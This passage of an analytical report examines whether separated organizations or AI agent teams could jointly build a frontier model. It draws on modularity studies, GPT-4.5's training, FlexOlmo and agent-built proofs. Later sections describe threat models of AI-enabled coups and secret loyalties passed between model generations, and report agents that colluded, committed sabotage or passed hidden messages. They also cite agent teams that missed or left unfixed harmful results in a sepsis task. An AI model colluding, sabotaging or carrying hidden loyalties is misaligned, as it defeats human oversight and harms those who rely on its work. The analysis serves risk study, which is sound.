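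*The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of the idea that people's ties match the technical connections in their work. Of the 50 studies that looked for this pattern in companies and industries, 70 percent found strong evidence of it, 22 percent found partial evidence, and 8 percent found none. The pattern is therefore common, but that alone doesn't make it a good idea.

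Another 64 studies compared the performance of companies that did and did not follow the pattern. In ten of them, companies did badly because of what Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization. They had organized themselves as if their product could be divided into independent parts, then discovered connections between the parts that nobody had known about. Ford, for example, tried in the 1990s and early 2000s to hand the design and testing of whole car modules to suppliers. It moved quickly and failed, while Hyundai moved more slowly and seemed to be succeeding. Explicit specifications can be insufficient even for a windshield wiper. Chrysler gave them to a supplier for the wipers of the Jeep Cherokee, but the supplier misunderstood some of them, and the two companies had to start again. The second attempt worked after their engineers began holding daily phone calls and meetings in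 person.

Companies did well in all 20 studies of what Colfer and Baldwin call partial mirroring, in which a company divides up the work but keeps knowledge of parts that others make. They warn that researchers like to study successful companies, so the studies may leave out failures. Still, the result is consistent with the evidence from jet engines.

In 13 studies, companies succeeded without matching their ties to their technology. Nine of those cases relied on close, usually long-lasting relationships between companies, with a common goal and plenty of shared information. Open projects, mostly in software, were the biggest exception, and ten of 18 studies of them found no mirroring. Volunteers on different continents could change the same module on the same day because everyone could see the current code, try a change and undo it if it failed. A secret AI project would lack that openness,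 so the success of open-source software is poor evidence that walled-off performers could build a model together.

### GPT-4.5 and the faulty sum

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and that April it published a video in which three of the people who built the model described its training. They had started planning about two years earlier, when they knew a large new computing cluster was coming. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes and quotations from the video, the project took hundreds of people and nearly all of OpenAI's effort.

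The people designing GPT-4.5 and the people building its computing system began working closely together six to nine months before the pre-training run. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says that they jointly settled the model's shape, its optimizer settings and even details of the functions inside it. They could therefore trade one resource for another. If the network was slow, for example, they could change the model to need less communication and more of another resource, so the team did not regard the network, the memory or the processors as a fixed bottleneck.

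If the specification were fixed in advance, a compute performer would build the agreed network, a code performer would design for it, and neither could offer the other a better trade-off. OpenAI's plans also kept changing after training began. The team launched the run with known problems unresolved, and some of the changes it made during the run helped more than anyone had expected. The team was also surprised by how differently parts of its method behaved at full size, even after a year of preparation that included large trial runs.

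The clearest example of a hidden connection was a bug in PyTorch's function for adding up numbers. During OpenAI's run, it caused several problems with different symptoms, which looked like separate faults. Some runs crashed only once in hundreds or thousands of steps, rarely enough that a busy team might have ignored the crashes. The team mainly suspected its own, more complicated code, and when staff voted on the most likely explanation, the correct one got the fewest votes. According to a column by the company Timewell, the function failed only with certain distributions of data and on a rarely used path through the code, where it read the wrong part of the computer's memory. An engineer found the faulty line by reading through the possible paths and realizing that OpenAI's run was using this one, and correcting the line fixed all the problems.

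In the five-performer project, this bug would have been spread across several compartments. The compute performer would see occasional crashes and suspect its chips. The code performer could test on sample data and find nothing, because the samples might lack the unusual distribution that triggered the fault. The data performer would have no reason to think that good text could crash a machine. To reproduce the error reliably, someone would need the real data, the real code and the records of the run, and probably only the integrator would have all three. The integrator would also have to recognize that complaints from different organizations had a single cause.

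A separate performer might still have found the bug. The engineer at OpenAI solved the problem by reading code, which a good code performer could also do if the integrator told it which code paths the run had taken. The story also offers some evidence for modular design, since OpenAI and nearly everyone else in the field had used other people's summation function for years without needing to look inside. But adding up numbers is about as easy to specify as a task can be. The specification was sound but the code did not meet it, so clear interfaces would not have removed the need for someone who could investigate across them.

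OpenAI has described the opposite confusion in its data systems. A machine whose processor sometimes did arithmetic wrongly and an 18-year-old bug in a widely used library both caused seemingly impossible crashes, which engineers at first thought had a single cause. They found that there were two by studying all the crashes together. Compartments would make such a study harder, because each performer would hold only its own crash reports.

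GPT-4.5 is several model generations old, and OpenAI's staff were trying to get the best possible model from new equipment, so their account does not prove that separated teams would have failed. Such teams might have produced a somewhat worse model more slowly. The staff also thought a far smaller team could by then retrain GPT-4, which suggests that a specification is much easier to write once somebody has built the system. A divided project to build a frontier model would lack that advantage, because nobody would have built such a model before.

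### Connections that a specification can include

Open training reports describe other connections between data, model design and hardware, and some of them would fit easily into a specification. One example is in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token goes to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek's chips could exchange data about three times faster within a server than between servers, so its engineers designed the model to send each token to experts on at most four servers.

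Whitney (2005), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, argues that physics often prevents designers from choosing modules freely, and that it constrains electronic chips less than mechanical products, which handle much more power. Although a model is software, one trained on thousands of chips is subject to the limits of the network between them. In DeepSeek's case the limit was known, so a rule-writer could have told the code performer to use at most four servers per token without explaining anything else about the data center.

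The effect of mathematics training on K2-Horizon's coding specialist would have been much harder to specify in advance, because the training helped at some model sizes and did harm at another. Someone who had tested only one size could have written the wrong rule for the others. For the Nemotron models, scores before fine-tuning did not reliably predict scores after it, so a data performer could meet every numerical target in its contract and still deliver data that made the final model worse.

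Developers predict some things well, and a rule like the K2-Horizon team's for setting the learning rate could be written into a contract. Specifications can probably cover more of each new model as prediction methods improve, but so far the teams that use these methods also rely on being able to revise their decisions.

### Modules trained apart and joined later

The best evidence for thin integration comes from *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit. It is designed to let organizations with private data, such as hospitals, contribute to a language model without handing the data over. Each data owner trains a module alone and at its own pace, and someone later joins the modules.

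The method starts with a finished public model of 7 billion weights. Each of its 32 layers has an attention part, which relates words to one another, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. A data owner takes a copy of the model and adds a second feedforward network beside the original one in every layer. The owner trains this new network, called an expert, and freezes the original network and the attention part. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the experts learn to work with it and therefore, indirectly, with each other.

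A router decides which experts work on each token. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token, expert i gets the score rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is another list of numbers describing the kind of text that expert i handles. The layer then combines the outputs Mᵢ(x) of the k experts with the highest scores:

y = Σ softmax(rᵢ · x) Mᵢ(x)

The softmax function turns scores into positive weights, so a higher-scoring expert has more influence. Developers normally train all the rᵢ together on everyone's data. In FlexOlmo, each owner starts its own rᵢ as an average of numerical summaries of its documents and adjusts it while training its expert. The integrator then stacks the rᵢ into one table and puts the experts side by side, which needs no further training. Because training never compared the mathematics expert with the code expert on any token, Shi and colleagues also subtract a small amount from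 each private expert's score, so that it must exceed the public model's score by a clear margin.

They tested a version with four experts, including the public one, on 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Experts trained without learning to coordinate | 38.8 |
| Mathematics model alone, the best single specialist | 42.5 |
| Best earlier merging method | 43.4 |
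| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data but twice the computation | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo's separate training did slightly better than joint training that used the same computation, but joint training on the same data, which used twice the computation, scored 3.7 points higher. FlexOlmo achieved about three-quarters of that joint run's improvement over the public model. The gap was much larger in programming, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the joint run scored 27.0. FlexOlmo's average was 47.8 with a short, optional round of router training on public text that resembled the private data, and 46.7 without it.

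The experts that had not learned to coordinate scored low, and joining them brought hardly any improvement, even though they came from the same public model and had good data. The frozen model works as a design rule in Clark and Baldwin's sense, except that it consists of billions of trained numbers instead of a written document. The division also follows Parnas's advice better than the five-performer project does, since each module hides one owner's data and no module is a step in a sequence.

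Shi and colleagues later added four more experts without retraining the first ones. The full model has 37 billion weights and scored 52.4 on a wider set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier merging method. They did not train a joint model of that size for comparison. They also added two experts to a stronger public model. The resulting model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a conventional model trained with the same amount of computation, but it needed two and a half times as much computation to run.

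All of this took place within one research project. The team assembled stand-ins for the private datasets, so there were no outside owners who might misread an instruction or refuse to explain a bad result. The shared public model had trained on a trillion tokens before any expert existed, while each expert trained on 50 billion. Most of the training was therefore central, and whoever did it faced all the usual problems of making a model.

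### Who ends up with the joined model

FlexOlmo protects data far better than it protects the model. Whoever joins the experts receives every weight and can run the complete system. That party cannot read the owners' documents directly and can recover very few of them from the weights. Shi and colleagues gave the joined model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and sampled ten continuations of each. The model reproduced 0.7 percent of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1 percent for a public model not trained on the data. For sensitive data, they recommend a training method that gives a formal privacy guarantee.

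An owner can also withdraw its expert. When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. But in a secret project, withdrawal would depend on the integrator's honesty, because an integrator that had kept a copy of the expert could put it back.

At frontier scale, the shared model would create another problem because every performer needs a copy of it for training. A project with five performers would hand out five copies of a powerful model before any of the parts were joined. In the four-expert test, the owner of the mathematics data could have kept a model that scored 42.5, not very far below the joined model's 47.8. A project that invests more in the shared model to make integration easier therefore gets less protection from its compartments.

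Performers could instead keep their experts on their own machines and exchange only intermediate results, as the parties in PC-MoE did. FlexOlmo can choose different experts in each of its 32 layers, so processing one token might require 32 round trips between organizations. At 20 milliseconds each, communication alone would add 0.64 seconds per token. This delay might be acceptable for overnight work but would be tiresome in conversation.

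Developers now use simpler kinds of merging for larger models. Cohere's technical report on Command A, a model with 111 billion weights released in 2025, describes training separate specialist models in areas such as code, mathematics and safety and then combining their weights. The K2-Horizon team merged its five specialists in much the same way within minutes, and both teams then had to train the merged model further. The merging step can therefore take very little work, but finding out what is wrong with the result still takes people who understand how the specialists were made. Each specialist is also a complete model, so this kind of merging does little for a project that wants to keep complete models from its performers.

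### A test at frontier scale

No published project has built a frontier-scale model with separated teams working to a fixed specification. A fair trial would compare two groups with the same chips, budget and source material. One would work as an ordinary laboratory. The other would consist of five organizations and an integrator, who would fix a specification on the first day and have no other contact about the work. The model's design should be new to both groups, since otherwise the second group could copy the specification's details from an earlier model.

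The loss in quality would be the difference in test scores after equal computation. Expressing it as the extra computation the separated group needed to catch up would also be useful, because a government can decide whether to accept using 20 percent more. The loss in time would be the extra calendar weeks, including those spent waiting for answers. A referee could also plant a rare fault in a shared library, like the one in PyTorch's summation function, and time how long each group took to find it.

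For the integrator problem, the most important measurement would be how often the integrator had to break the rules by looking inside a part or changing the specification. The referee would record each exception and what the integrator learned from it. If the separated group produced an excellent model after two hundred exceptions, this would show that separate organizations can build one together, but the integrator would still have ended up understanding most of it. A slightly worse model with only three exceptions would be a much more encouraging result for a project that wants its integrator to need little knowledge of the parts.

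Two frontier runs would be extremely expensive, so a sensible sponsor would start with smaller models at several sizes and see whether the penalty for separation grows with size. Small trials could show that a specification fails, but not that it would work at full scale, because some of GPT-4.5's surprises appeared only at that scale. The trial should also continue through a second, larger model built to the same interfaces, because greater size made the clean interface of the jet-engine gearboxes fail.

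## How few people or AI agents it takes to assemble a frontier model

In OpenAI's April 2025 video about GPT-4.5, staff estimated that five to ten people could train GPT-4 again, two years after its release. Training it the first time had taken hundreds of people. An integrator that small would be much easier to guard and audit than a company of hundreds, but each member would have much more power.

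### Repeating a known recipe

The estimate was a quick answer in a conversation and covered only repeating a training run. Those five to ten people would have used OpenAI's existing computers, software and data, which many others had built, and they would have known from the start that the design worked. Weights & Biases links the smaller team to the way model designers and systems engineers had worked together on GPT-4.5. Building GPT-4.5, which was a new model, still took hundreds of people.

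The same gap between repeating and discovering appears in the costs. Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. Better post-training methods later allowed the same performance with about $20 million of pretraining. The training run became roughly ten times cheaper, but the whole development effort may not have, because researchers needed more computing power for experiments.

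A divided project could therefore need hundreds of people to reach the frontier and still lose much of its protection within a few years, because a handful of its former integrators, with enough chips and data, could probably rebuild the old model elsewhere by then. This would matter more for a capability that stays dangerous than for commercial advantage, since the frontier would have moved on.

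To compare the benefits and dangers of a small team, suppose again that each person who knows the whole system has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in any year. Suppose also that each has a 20 percent chance of refusing an improper order and raising the alarm. Both rates are invented. If n people decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.8ⁿ.

| People who know the whole | Chance of a leak in six years | Chance that nobody objects |
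|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 80% |
| 5 | 14% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 50 | 78% | about 0.001% |

Real colleagues don't decide independently. A leader can choose loyal staff, and people often stay quiet when everyone around them does, so the last column is too optimistic for large teams. Still, a smaller team makes a leak less likely and an improper order more likely to succeed.

### Two very large jobs done mostly by agents

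AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, could further reduce the number of people needed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure Anthropic gave in September for Claude's share of its research. "Leads" is a vague word, and a person may still choose the question and judge the result. But 26 percent is a lot of work for a company to hand over, and METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also suggests that AI is doing a large share of the work.

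The most detailed accounts of agents assembling something very large come from mathematics. Both main examples used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave them occasional instructions, such as asking them to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others, so that an agent can find one that is ready to prove.

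Anthropic then tried the job without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof a seventh as long as the first. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier project, so they were partly following a known plan, but they organized the work themselves.

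The startup Axiom Math set out to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that people first divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Lead agents then broke up the hardest arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote code. An agent that needed an unproved result could ask another agent to prove it, and all the finished work went into one shared repository.

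These are very small teams for the amount of work. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) reports that formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, just one part of the classification, took 15 people six years. But the headcounts are slightly misleading. Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) names four people who built Prove2Me, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, four of them core. Both projects also relied on years of work by Lean's developers. Axiom's staff had to build a new caching system mid-project because the agents wrote code faster than Lean could recheck it.

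### Why proofs are easier to divide than models

A theorem's statement is an almost perfect interface. Once Lean has accepted a proof, any other agent can use the theorem without reading the proof, which is the kind of information hiding Parnas recommended. The agents don't need to trust one another, because Lean rejects a faulty proof whether its author was careless or dishonest. If every piece passes and the statements match, the whole proof is correct.

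Nothing comparable exists for most of the work on a model. No program can certify that a batch of training text is good, and even early test scores can mislead, as the Nemotron team found. Finding out that the parts don't work well together might take an entire training run.

Han also describes a Tsinghua University project whose system formalized independent results in parallel, which made the work 4.2 times faster. When a change could affect the whole project, the system handled it one at a time. Most of the integrator's decisions in model training are probably changes of this kind, since a new data mix or learning rate affects everything that follows. Agents will probably take over integration first in the parts of model-building that are closer to mathematics, such as speeding up code whose correct output is known.

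Even with a perfect checker, the proof projects needed someone with a view of the whole. The Fermat agents needed a shared map. Lean checks only that a proof matches its statement, so someone also had to confirm that the statement was the right theorem. Anthropic did this by comparing it with the version in Lean's standard library.

Axiom ran into a harder problem when its agents discovered that a step in a 1986 proof by John Walter was wrong and produced a counterexample. The company consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. Mathematicians devised a new route based on a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976, and the agents proved a new theorem to complete it. The checker could expose the faulty step, but repairing the proof took people who knew how the whole argument fitted together. In an AI project, parts would probably fail to fit together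 more often, and without such clear evidence of where the problem was.

### Agents in separate compartments

Agents could still help a divided project if each one saw only its own part of the work and no human saw the whole. One agent might clean data, another adjust the training code, and a third compare their reports, while the engineers saw only whether the model passed its tests.

Agents would have one major advantage over people as integrators, because a project can erase an agent's working memory after each task, whereas former human integrators remember what they learned. The project could replace its integrating agents every day without more people learning the secret.

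Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents already used some of the necessary tools. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed computing environment with a controlled gateway as its only connection to the outside. A program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another system reviewed the agents' actions later. But Anthropic separated the sandboxes because a single shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents. All the agents still shared a database of tasks and notes and a repository of finished work, so anyone who could open both would have had the whole project.

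A complete log of what the agents tried and why it worked contains architectural knowledge in a form that is easier to copy than an engineer's memory. But keeping the logs away from people would make the agents hard to supervise, and if the project deletes them, nobody can later find out whether an agent sabotaged the model. The best compromise may be to encrypt the logs and require several organizations to agree before anyone opens them.

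Agents may also work poorly under these conditions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have more trouble as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Compartments suit the tool-like arrangement, but tracing a fault across several parts often requires agents to cooperate as equals. Some agents in the experiments also colluded or committed sabotage, so separating two performers' staff would offer little protection if their agents found a way to pass messages.

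### One system with access to everything

A project in a hurry would find it simpler to give one team of agents all the data, code, computers and test results. That team would then be the integrator, and whoever gave it instructions would effectively hold the complete capability.

This person would not need to understand most of the work. Peng could steer the Fermat project with short requests because the agents handled the details. The director of an obedient team of agents would also not have to bargain with anyone, whereas General Groves had to bargain with the scientists at Los Alamos. Directing such a team would provide the benefits of architectural knowledge without the years needed to acquire it.

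*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why this matters beyond a single project. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate, which spreads power through society. AI companies have a similar check, because many researchers need access to the strongest models to do their jobs. Once AI can do the research, leaders could keep that access for themselves, citing security or productivity.

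Secret loyalties would also become easier to install. At present this would take a lot of technical work and be hard to hide from colleagues. A chief executive with exclusive control of capable research agents could order them to do all of that work, then have each generation of models pass the loyalty on to the next. Davidson and colleagues imagine a US government project whose director gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. The project would move from the bottom row of the earlier table to the top while the amount of work it could do kept growing.

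Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, and on agents that obey improper orders. Research has since become much more automated, but people still lead most of it at Anthropic, if its 26 percent figure is right. Davidson and colleagues also accept that methods for detecting secret loyalties may improve. They want developers to train research agents to refuse to install such loyalties or help anyone get around security, and to have agents alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. This would restore some of the protection that reluctant employees provide now, as long as the person in charge could not retrain the agents first.

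Their other remedies come closer to dividing the project. They want employees to keep their influence over development even after AI could replace them, and would share AI research capabilities with employees and auditors. They would also encourage separate companies to fine-tune models and sell access to them, and discourage AI developers from designing their own chips. These proposals spread power but conflict with secrecy, because employees can object to an improper order only if they know enough to recognize it.

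### Who checks the assembled system

A team of agents can also cause harm even when no one gives an improper order, because none of the agents checks the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using five Anthropic models. The standard software team was much like a divided AI project. A manager agent split the job into eight modules and gave each to a different coder, and the coders could not message one another.

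One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people. Even with perfect choices, this would cost:

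(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to decide how far to favor safety over cost. A more capable model does not guarantee a safer team. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and at most about 5 points for the remaining two. But on the second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points.

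Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the complete program and noticed harmful results less often than single agents did. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem, often because it lay outside their own module. Across all five models, these differences accounted for most of the gap.

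| Arrangement on the sepsis task | Extra cases caught, compared with the standard team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

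One of the eight coders was the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work, and it seems to have made the coders more cautious rather than more thorough. Having both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system did not close the gap on this task, and neither did reviews or a rule that coders must report concerns to the manager.

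The study covers only Claude models, and its explanation holds up less well on the news task, where testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The goals were also impossible to meet together, so a team's lower safety score partly reflects a different choice between them. But the sepsis result fits a familiar human problem, in which several people share a duty and each assumes someone else is doing it. Two-person control could fail in the same way if each person relied on the other to read the request.

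This is awkward for a project built on compartments, because the safety lead worked by seeing the whole and being able to change it, much like an integrator. The project could limit the lead to testing the assembled model and reporting faults, but the sepsis figures suggest that this would lose much of the benefit. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing and noticing, the single agent's advantage over the standard team fell from 24 points to 17. When they also accounted for attempts to fix problems, it fell to 4. A lead without access to every part would therefore need the power to make the performers fix the faults it found, and to hold back the model until they did.

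The project would also have to choose which model to use as the lead. Each of these teams ran all its agents on a single model, so in a real project a safety lead set up this way would share any secret loyalty the builders had. Davidson and colleagues point out that models from several equally capable projects could monitor one another, but that this stops working once one project is far ahead. That project would have to rely on people or weaker outside models, and either might miss what a stronger model had hidden.
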